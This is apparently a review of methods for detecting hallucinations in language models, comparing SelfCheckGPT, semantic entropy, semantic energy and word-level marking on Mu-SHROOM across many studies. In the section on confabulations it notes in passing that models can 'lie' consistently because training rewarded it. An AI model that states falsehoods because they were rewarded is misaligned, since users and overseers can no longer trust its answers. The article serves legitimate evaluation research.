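For the two scores based on token probabilities, a positive correlation means that GPT-3 gave lower probabilities to the text of worse passages.

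With 238 passages, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.78 correlation runs from about 0.73 to 0.83, well above the 0.57 for average token log-probability. All the SelfCheckGPT versions used the same samples, but their correlations range from 0.58 to 0.78, so the comparison method matters a great deal. The rarest-word version does surprisingly well though it only counts words. A word that appeared once in 21 GPT-3 versions of the same biography was often part of an error.

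Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues also tried to estimate GPT-3's with a different model. They used LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to calculate probabilities for the tokens in GPT-3's passages. The average token log-probability had a correlation of only 0.22 with severity. The score based on the least likely token in each sentence had a correlation of −0.23, so these tokens tended to have higher probabilities in the worse passages. The same score from GPT-J, a smaller model, had a correlation of −0.51.

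Manakul and colleagues suggest that models have different writing habits, so one model may give a low probability to a word that another uses often. That explains a weak correlation better than a negative one. The negative correlation may also arise because accurate biographies contain specific names and dates, to which a weaker model gives low probabilities, while invented ones rely more on stock phrases. Either way, token probabilities seem useful for judging severity only when they come from the model that wrote the text.

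### Samples compared with a reference text

A sample can contain errors, so Manakul and colleagues also used the same methods to compare each sentence with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article.

| Version | Pearson correlation, 20 samples | Pearson correlation, Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word | 0.65 | 0.29 |
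| NLI | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Prompt | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The prompt version's correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when it used a reference paragraph instead of sampled answers. Noise in the human ratings therefore doesn't explain why the sampled version reached only 0.78, since the same ratings allowed a correlation of at least 0.86. Some of the gap probably comes from false statements that GPT-3 repeated and true ones that it didn't. The reference paragraph is also imperfect, because some claims in an eight-sentence biography can't be checked against it.

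BERTScore's results hardly changed when it was given real facts, so its weakness is probably in how it compares sentences. Two sentences that differ only in a date are very similar, even if one is false. The rarest-word version got much worse because one paragraph has too few words for useful counts.

### The wholly fabricated passages

Manakul and colleagues' counts imply that 32 of the biographies (13%) are wholly fabricated and have the maximum severity of 1. GPT-3 had presumably learned nothing about these people and wrote a different life each time, so these biographies could raise the correlation considerably. The study does not report the correlation without them, but their effect can be estimated.

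A signal that gave one score to the 32 fabricated passages and a single lower score to all the others would have a rank correlation of about 0.59 with the ratings. This is higher than the 0.54 for GPT-3's average token log-probability and equal to the figure for the question-answering version. Such a signal would not distinguish a nearly perfect biography from one that is mostly wrong, so a rank correlation of this size does not prove that a signal tracks severity across its whole range.

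The prompt version's rank correlation of 0.78 is too high to come from the 32 fabricated passages alone. If it ranked all 32 at the top, the correlation among the other 206 would have to be about 0.67. If it ranked some of the 32 lower, that correlation would have to be even higher. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the NLI version and 0.29 for average token log-probability. These rough figures ignore ties among the 206 passages, but they suggest that the two best versions track severity among partly accurate biographies.

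### Major and minor errors

A score can track the severity of a passage without measuring the severity of any single sentence. If it flags every faulty sentence equally, a passage with more faulty sentences will still get a higher average. The formulas give little reason to expect the scores to reflect the severity of individual sentences. The prompt version measures how many samples fail to support a sentence, and one wrong year can be enough that none of them support it.

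In the Hasagić biography, for example, the prompt version gave 1.0 to the first sentence, which has the wrong birth date and wrongly calls him a midfielder. It gave 0.9 to a sentence whose only error is his debut year. Sawczyn and colleagues also scored each fact separately, by asking whether the samples supported it. In the debut sentence, the country he played for scored 0.05 and the year 0.85, a difference that the single sentence score doesn't show.

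Manakul and colleagues tested whether the scores could find major errors in the 206 passages that were not wholly fabricated. A detector had to rank the 485 sentences with major errors above the 631 with minor errors and the 516 accurate ones. The prompt version reached an AUC-PR of 0.53, compared with 0.30 by chance. BERTScore reached 0.46, NLI 0.45 and average token log-probability 0.39.

A detector can beat chance here without distinguishing major errors from minor ones. If it separated faulty sentences from accurate ones perfectly but could not judge severity, it would score about 0.43, because 485 of the 1,116 faulty sentences are major. NLI scores barely higher than this. The prompt version does better, so its scores must partly reflect how bad an error is, but much less than its passage-level correlation suggests. Even with the Wikipedia paragraph in place of the samples, it reached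 only 0.65.

Finding errors of any kind was easier. When Manakul and colleagues grouped major and minor errors together and included all the passages, the prompt version had an AUC-PR of 0.93 and the NLI version had 0.92, compared with 0.73 for chance.

### The judge and the number of samples

The best version used ChatGPT to check whether GPT-3's samples supported GPT-3's sentences. This is not strictly an internal signal, because it depends on a second model. ChatGPT might also have drawn partly on facts about some of the people from its training data. The NLI version also uses a second model, DeBERTa, but it is small and was trained to compare texts, so it is less likely to have learned those facts.

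Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 judge its own text. To save money, they used only four samples per passage. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT was the judge and used the same number of samples. The two models gave the same answer in 82% of 7,632 comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. GPT-3 could check its own text nearly as well as ChatGPT could check it. Less capable models, including a smaller GPT-3 and LLaMA, failed.

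Cutting the number of samples from 20 to four lowered the ChatGPT version's correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. The rarest-word version needed the most samples before its results levelled off. Using fewer samples reduces the cost of the prompt version, which needs a separate judgement for every pair of sentence and sample. At the prices of the time, the full set of comparisons cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3.

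Later studies tried other judges on the same biographies. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for both GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the judges to reason before answering changed the correlations to 0.76 and 0.78, respectively. If the original result had come from the judge's own knowledge, GPT-4o should have done clearly better than Llama.

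Sawczyn and colleagues used the larger Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and reached an AUC-PR of 0.94 for finding errors of any kind, about the same as the original. A more elaborate prompt made no real difference. The result on GPT-3's biographies therefore holds across judges, as long as they are capable enough. But these tests reuse the original passages and ratings, so they cannot show whether newer models also contradict themselves when they hallucinate.

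### Longer text and newer models

The relationship has generally been weaker on other text. Sawczyn and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 460 answers that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B wrote to varied requests for information. The answers average 12 sentences, compared with eight in the biographies. They are mostly correct, though human annotators had marked hallucinations in 22% of the sentences.

With 20 samples per answer, the prompt version had an AUC-PR of 0.47 and the NLI version 0.33, compared with 0.22 by chance. The prompt version covered about a third of the distance from chance to a perfect score, whereas on the biographies it covered about three quarters. Part of the drop may be because a later version of GPT-3.5 produced the samples, as the version that wrote the original answers was no longer available. The samples may therefore have differed from the original answers even where those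 were correct. The labels are yes-or-no, so this test doesn't measure severity.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, come closer to repeating the original comparison with newer models. They asked five models for biographies of 500 people and drew ten samples for each. One of their scores uses the same ratio as SelfCheckGPT's NLI version, inverted so that high values mean agreement. They correlated this score with the share of correct sentences. For another score, they split the answer into separate claims and measured how strongly the samples support each one.

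| Model | Sentences, SelfCheckGPT's NLI ratio | Claims, support from samples | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.34 | 0.70 | not available |

The sentence score's Pearson correlation is only 0.33 to 0.52 for newer models, compared with 0.74 for the NLI version on GPT-3's biographies. Newer models may contradict themselves less when they are wrong, but the drop could also have other causes. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the sentences by comparing them with Wikipedia and gave no partial credit for minor errors. Newer models may also invent fewer whole biographies, which would leave fewer of the passages that are easiest to rank.

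The results for claims show that much of the relationship remains in newer models when answers are compared claim by claim. Bouchard and colleagues correlated the claim scores with the share of correct claims, which is a better measure of how much of an answer is false. The automatic judge accepted 65% to 79% of the claims but only 35% to 53% of the sentences, presumably because one false claim can cause a whole sentence to be rejected. Averaging over claims therefore distinguishes an answer with one false claim per sentence from one that is invented throughout.

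The correlation also depends on how the score counts samples that don't mention a claim. When Bouchard and colleagues scored claims with SelfCheckGPT's ratio, which ignores the "neither" verdict, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.40 for GPT-4o and from 0.68 to 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The hand-worked example, in which one sample doesn't mention the claim, suggests why. A claim that no sample mentions can get almost any score under that ratio.

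The relationship also depends on the subject. Bouchard and colleagues asked the same five models to write about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. On these topics, the best score for each model had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.62, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 on the biographies. Many of the sentence scores had correlations of zero or below. One possible reason is that a model can write many different true sentences about a mountain, so its samples may differ without any being wrong.

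Samples can also agree on something false. *IUQ* (2026) gives an example of several sampled biographies that are very similar but rest on false information. It argues that models make up facts in long answers to keep the text logically consistent. An early mistake about someone's profession could lead to an invented education and career that fit it. Samples that share the first mistake may also share many of the later ones.

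### Mathematics and short answers

Muhammed and colleagues also tested graded labels on mathematics answers. They gave GPT-4o 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, and collected five answers to each. GPT-3.5 and human annotators together labelled one answer per problem as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The Pearson correlation with these labels was 0.30 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt version and 0.05 for NLI.

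These labels allow little correlation with severity, because 823 of the answers are major errors and only 38 are minor ones. The test mostly measures how well a method tells right answers from wrong ones, and the prompt version was more useful for this than its correlation of 0.30 suggests. Its AUC-PR for picking out accurate answers was 0.57, against 0.14 by chance. NLI reached only 0.17, probably because DeBERTa was trained to compare ordinary sentences and cannot follow a mathematical solution.

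Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested SelfCheckGPT on 17 datasets with four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used five samples per question, and GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated. The NLI version's AUC depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
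| Summarising | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about scientific theorems | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Writing code | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The score is close to guessing on theorems. On question answering, a score calculated from the model's own token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, did slightly better than NLI for all four models, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.76. Sampling's clear advantage over token probabilities on GPT-3 therefore does not hold in general. In biographies from newer models, token probability was also more closely related to accuracy than the sentence score was for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it was useless for both Gemini models.

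Users of a closed model may not be able to see its token probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's text alone, including the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. The methods were tested on question answering with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several kinds of evidence, such as agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence, did well under most conditions.

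## Semantic entropy tested against right and wrong answers

Semantic entropy is an inconsistency score designed for questions with short answers. It gives each question one score, based on how widely the model's sampled answers differ in meaning, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer separately. In the original tests, from 2023 and 2024, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.8. Some later tests found similar results, but others found it no better than guessing.

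### Wordings and meanings

If researchers calculate entropy directly over a model's answers, every difference in wording looks like uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which merges answers with the same meaning before the calculation. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings would still be 0.94, although the model would give 90% of its probability to Paris. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33.

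### The calculation step by step

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be true too.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up.
4. The entropy is calculated over the groups.

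In symbols, with the first sum running over the answers in a group and the second over the groups,

P(group) = Σ P(answer | question)

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group).

The group probabilities are first divided by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. "He was born on 3 May 1970" entails "He was born in 1970", but not the reverse. The second model's input also includes the question, since "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything. To save work, the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. For ten answers, this takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

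For models that don't reveal their token probabilities, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, propose a discrete version that only counts answers:

P(group) ≈ answers in the group / answers sampled.

They also changed the main formula, which gave every group equal weight when averaging −log P(group) in the 2023 version and weights each group by its probability in the 2024 version. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford research group behind both papers, reports that this gave much better results. It adds that bugs in the earlier code made the 2023 results worse, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. The post estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. A probe that predicts semantic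 entropy from activations can avoid most of this computation.

### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a model says five times that a company was founded in 1998, three times that it was 1999 and twice that it was 2001. The discrete version gives the three groups probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

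Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0, when all ten have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 whether that meaning is right or wrong.

The formula uses the sizes of the groups of answers but not their content. If a model gives a drug dose as 5 mg five times, 6 mg three times and 7 mg twice, the entropy is 1.03 nats. It is also 1.03 nats if the answers are 5 mg, 50 mg and 500 mg in the same proportions, though one of those doses could be fatal. Semantic entropy could correlate with severity if models tend to make worse errors on the questions where their answers vary most, but the formula does not guarantee this.

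### The original tests

Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, and two sets of about 8,000 questions. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a paragraph it is given. In TriviaQA, it answers trivia questions from memory. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE-L. They also labeled 200 answers from each dataset by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs for 89% of CoQA answers and 96% of TriviaQA answers.

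These are the results for the largest model, with ten samples per question:

| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 82.3% | 50.6% |
| Average number of meanings, correct answers | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| Average number of meanings, incorrect answers | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUC, number of meanings | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| AUC, entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC, semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |

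Semantic entropy beat entropy over wordings by only about 0.01 on CoQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA. The averages also imply that many errors were consistent. CoQA questions answered incorrectly averaged only 1.77 distinct meanings across ten samples, so all ten must have had the same meaning on at least 23% of those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six newer models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which answered in full sentences. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches and elementary mathematics. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left these passages out because the models made too few errors with them. GPT-4 labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers chose GPT-4 because,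 of the several labelling methods they checked, it matched human judgement best.

| Method | Average AUC over 30 pairs of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it its other samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Probe trained to predict errors from activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead was now about 0.1, probably in part because a full sentence can be worded in more ways than a short phrase. The discrete version did about as well as the standard one. The models' averages ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81, so the result did not depend on one unusual model.

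Both studies labelled answers as right or wrong, so they tested whether semantic entropy detects errors, not whether it correlates with their severity. A date wrong by a day got the same label as one wrong by a century.

### Claims in biographies

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but had received little detailed coverage. The researchers used GPT-4 to split the biographies into 150 claims, checked each by hand, and found that 45 were false.

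The researchers had a model write six questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They did this instead of sampling the biographies again because one version might describe a person's family where another describes their career. For each question, they calculated the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set its entropy to the maximum, because consistent answers of this kind would otherwise have made the model look certain.

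This method had a higher AUC than two alternatives: asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and asking it the same question after showing it the sampled answers. The advantage was less clear when the scores were used to discard claims. After the most suspicious 20% were removed, the second alternative left a slightly more accurate set of claims than this method did. With only 45 false claims, small differences like this could be due to chance. The labels were again true or false, unlike the graded ratings that Manakul and colleagues collected for GPT-3's biographies.

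### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the software draws. For example, given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

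The definition excludes errors that a model learned from false training data, such as common misconceptions. It also excludes systematic reasoning failures and cases where a model "lies" because training rewarded it for doing so. A model can make any of these errors consistently. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement of the work, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

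The labels in the tests cover all errors, including those the method isn't meant to find, so Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody labelled which errors were confabulations. The definition of a confabulation also depends on the same variation that semantic entropy measures, so good results on confabulations alone would be partly guaranteed by definition. An independent test would need other evidence that an error was arbitrary, such as a search of the training data showing that the fact was missing.

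Arbitrary answers can also be right by luck. If the model's main answer about sotorasib happened to be the correct one, KRAS G12C, high semantic entropy would count as a false alarm, even though it correctly showed that the answer was unreliable.

### Mistakes in the entailment step

Semantic entropy depends on the second model grouping the answers correctly. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa and compared its decisions with their own on 300 cases from each dataset. Its accuracy was about 93% on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA, but it was 61% on CoQA at a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsense. They found a temperature of 0.5 worked best. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and used GPT-3.5 to group the full-sentence answers because it agreed well with human raters.

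The algorithm can group answers too narrowly or too broadly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The algorithm put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The OATML post describes another case, where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Merging answers like these lowers the entropy and can hide an error.

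Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, argue that requiring entailment in both directions is too strict. They give six answers to a question about which planet is third from the sun:

- It is Earth
- The answer is Earth
- I think it could be Earth
- The answer is Saturn
- It is not Earth, it's Saturn
- Mars

A person would probably see three groups, but the entailment method produced five. It separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because the first entails the second, but the second does not explicitly rule out Earth. Three groups of three, two and one give an entropy of 1.01 nats, while the five groups give 1.56. The higher entropy makes the model look much less certain than it is, mainly because it phrased some answers differently.

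Abdaljalil and colleagues instead group answers by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their score, SINdex, also accounts for how similar the answers within each group are. With Llama 2 7B, it had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on four datasets, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for semantic entropy. But they also used embeddings to label the answers, counting an answer as correct only if its embedding was almost identical to that of the reference answer. A correct answer in different words could therefore be labelled a hallucination, and the labels may favour a detector that uses the same kind of comparison.

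A looser entailment rule could also fix some of these cases. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That rule would probably group both the two BSkyB dates and the two Saturn answers.

### Unseen meanings and raw scores

Ten samples may miss some of the answers that a model could give. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the discrete version therefore tends to underestimate semantic entropy. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. One of their solutions, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen only once. Applied to answers, with k meanings among n samples and f meanings that occur only once,

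estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f).

If ten answers fall into four meanings, in groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 meanings, one of which has not appeared yet.

McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with one based on how strongly the answers entail each other, and used the result to correct the entropy. They took the standard semantic entropy of 100 samples as the true value. On five models and four datasets, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the ten-sample estimate by about one third to two thirds. Used alone as a detector, the estimated number of meanings matched or beat most of the more complicated methods they tested. But the Good–Turing formula cannot help if all ten answers agree, because it then estimates only one meaning.

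Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that, in some datasets, nearly half of the questions on which all the samples agreed had wrong answers. Semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the samples agree, so its AUC on these questions is exactly 0.5.

Ma and colleagues' method uses logits, the raw scores a model calculates for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as 2 and 0, about 0.88 and 0.12. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information is useful because logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data. Their score, semantic energy, is based on the average negative logit of the tokens in a group of answers, so low logits mean high uncertainty.

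| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic energy, all questions | Semantic energy, all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese questions | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese questions | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The AUCs in the last column are better than guessing but still low. Users of a closed model usually cannot see its logits, so the method mainly suits open models.

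### New labels and newer models

Automatic labels can affect how good a detector appears. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several detectors on three question-answering datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared labels based on ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure Kuhn and colleagues used, with labels from GPT-4o mini. On 200 answers, the score for agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would do better on ordinary answers, as it did in the hand checks by Kuhn and colleagues.

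Semantic entropy held up better than most other detectors when GPT-4o mini supplied the labels. Its average AUC went from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral. But the average length of the samples, a much simpler score, did almost as well. When the prompt included five example answers, length had an AUC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as hallucinations, so these scores may have partly detected refusals rather than false statements.

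Two studies from 2026 found much weaker results. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested compressed open models, including Qwen3 14B, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. On 200 of the questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51 with each of the three sizes of DeBERTa used to group the answers. SINdex had an AUC of 0.45. On the full set of 790 questions, a simple comparison of spelling put all ten answers in one group for 40% of questions, and embeddings did so for 79%.

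Training a model to be a helpful assistant may be part of the cause. On a 200-question test, Qwen3 14B gave ten matching answers to 1% of the questions before this training and 28.5% after it. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, at 5.5%, and Mistral 7B, at 1%. In one series of models, most of the increase came when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Liu's result does not contradict the original claims, because misconceptions are among the errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude. The labels were also poor, since they came from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and their agreement with TruthfulQA's own reference answers had a kappa of only 0.49. Noisy labels push any detector's AUC towards 0.5, but they don't fully explain the result, because the entropy of the model's token probabilities reached 0.60 on the full set.

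Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a more recent commercial model, GPT-5.4, on seven tasks. They sampled 10 answers to each question (20 for the cheques) and grouped them by embeddings instead of entailment. The table compares the AUC of semantic entropy with that of two other scores: an entropy calculated from the similarities between answers without grouping them, and a score that combines token probabilities across the samples.

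| Task | Semantic entropy | Entropy from similarities | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

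Each task had at most 200 examples, and the one on regulatory filings had only 30, so small differences mean little. Several tasks also gave the model a text to read, a setup that Farquhar and colleagues had avoided.

Consistent errors explain only part of the poor results. On the financial summaries, 99% of the hallucinated cases had all their answers in one group, but the score based on similarities still reached 0.75, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping ignored. The cheques show a similar pattern, perhaps because two amounts that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings. A stricter threshold for grouping might have recovered some of this information. On reading comprehension, similarities were hardly more useful than groups, so the model's wrong answers were probably consistent.

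Token probabilities could be used to find some of the errors on which all the samples agreed. When all the samples agreed, the typical hallucination had a higher token-based score than the typical sound answer on six of the seven tasks. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the task, scored below the median sound answer.

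## Uncertainty compared with word-by-word human marking

Semantic entropy gives one score to a whole answer or claim. A high score can suggest that an answer about someone's birth contains an error, but it doesn't show whether the place or the year is wrong. To test whether a signal can locate errors, researchers need text in which the false words are already marked, such as the Mu-SHROOM and HalluEntity datasets. On both, simple measures of a model's uncertainty located errors poorly, partly because models are also uncertain about many correct words.

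### Marked answers in 14 languages

In the 2025 Mu-SHROOM competition, 43 teams tried to find the hallucinated parts of answers in 14 languages, and they sent in 2,618 submissions. The competition was part of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) describes the test set of 1,905 answers. It has about 150 answers in each of ten languages, including Arabic, English and Hindi, and about 100 each in Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi. The answers come from 38 open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

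In its forerunner, SHROOM, the subject of *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), teams had to label whole definitions, translations and paraphrases as hallucinated or not, as *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024) explains. They did not have to mark where an error was. The organisers scored the teams on accuracy and on how well their estimated probabilities of hallucination correlated with the reference values.

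In Mu-SHROOM, several annotators marked the parts of each answer that they considered hallucinated. The soft label of a word is the share of annotators who marked it, and the hard label records whether a majority did. Here is an invented answer with five annotators:

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in | 0 | 0 | sound |
| March | 2 | 0.4 | sound |
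| 1932 | 5 | 1 | hallucinated |
| in | 0 | 0 | sound |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.6 | hallucinated |

The competition compares a system's marks with the hard labels using intersection over union, or overlap:

overlap = characters that both marked / characters that either marked.

If neither marked anything, the overlap is 1. Suppose a system marks "March 1932", which is 10 characters with the space. The hard labels cover 8 characters, 4 of which the system also marked, so the overlap is 4/14, or 0.29. A system that marked all 39 characters would get 8/39, or 0.21, which is the share of the answer that is hallucinated. On the real test set, marking everything scores 0.54 in Swedish and 0.19 in Spanish, so the share of hallucinated text varies greatly between languages.

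The other measure is the rank correlation between a system's probabilities and the soft labels. A system would get a perfect score on the example if it gave "1932" the highest probability, then "Lyon", then "March", and the same low value to everything else.

### How evident an error is

The annotators marked words without rating how bad each error was, so the soft labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each word, mainly reflect how evident an error was to them rather than how severe it was. Bala, Abubakar and colleagues (2025), in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, nonetheless state their aim as understanding "hallucination occurrences and severity in English".

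Suppose an answer calls Sydney the capital of Australia and gives a drug dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. All five annotators might mark the wrong capital, while only two mark the wrong dose. The capital then gets a soft label of 1 and the dose gets 0.4, although only the wrong dose could kill someone. The hard labels leave out the dose, so a detector that found it would lose points for a false alarm.

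Soft labels may still correlate with extent, since people easily notice a passage that is invented from start to finish. Testing this would require severity ratings of the same answers. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) expresses hope of finding an annotation scheme that accounts for severity and handles disagreement better.

Disagreement about where an error starts and ends also affects the soft labels. In the museum example, the month may be correct, and two annotators may have marked it only because they treated the date as one unit. The organisers reported high disagreement over which words to mark, and this may explain many of the intermediate values.

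### Consistency measured for each token

Most sampling methods can't score single words, because repeated answers rarely have the same words in the same places. Wastl and colleagues solve this by aligning the answers. They ask the original model the same question at least 30 more times. For each token in the original answer, a multilingual model called XLM-R finds the closest match in each new answer and measures how similar the two are. The median similarity is the token's consistency score, and tokens that score below a threshold count as hallucinated. Each word takes the label of the majority of its tokens.

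They also tried aligning the original answer with 120 answers from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. Because this version relies on a second model, it is not an internal signal. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o mini to write five answers and then pick out the false parts of the original.

| Method | Overlap, ten languages | Overlap, four languages without calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 0.38 | 0.27 |
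| Consistency with the model's own answers | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Consistency with GPT-4o mini's answers | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini prompted to find false parts | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Across the ten languages, self-consistency was barely better than marking everything, and nearly all of its lead came from Hindi and Italian. In the other eight, both methods had an average overlap of about 0.40, and self-consistency did worse in Chinese and Swedish.

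The low sampling temperature may be one reason, because a model is more likely to repeat its mistakes at low temperatures. Wastl and colleagues used low temperatures, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, to stay close to the settings that had produced the original answers, while Manakul and colleagues used 1 for SelfCheckGPT. In one test with only five new answers per question, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the overlap from 0.36 to 0.41. The alignment may be another reason, since XLM-R could give two different years a fairly high similarity score.

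The method also depends on its threshold, which Wastl and colleagues set separately for each model using answers with known labels. They had no such answers for Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi, so they used thresholds from other models or languages, and the method's small lead over marking everything shrank further.

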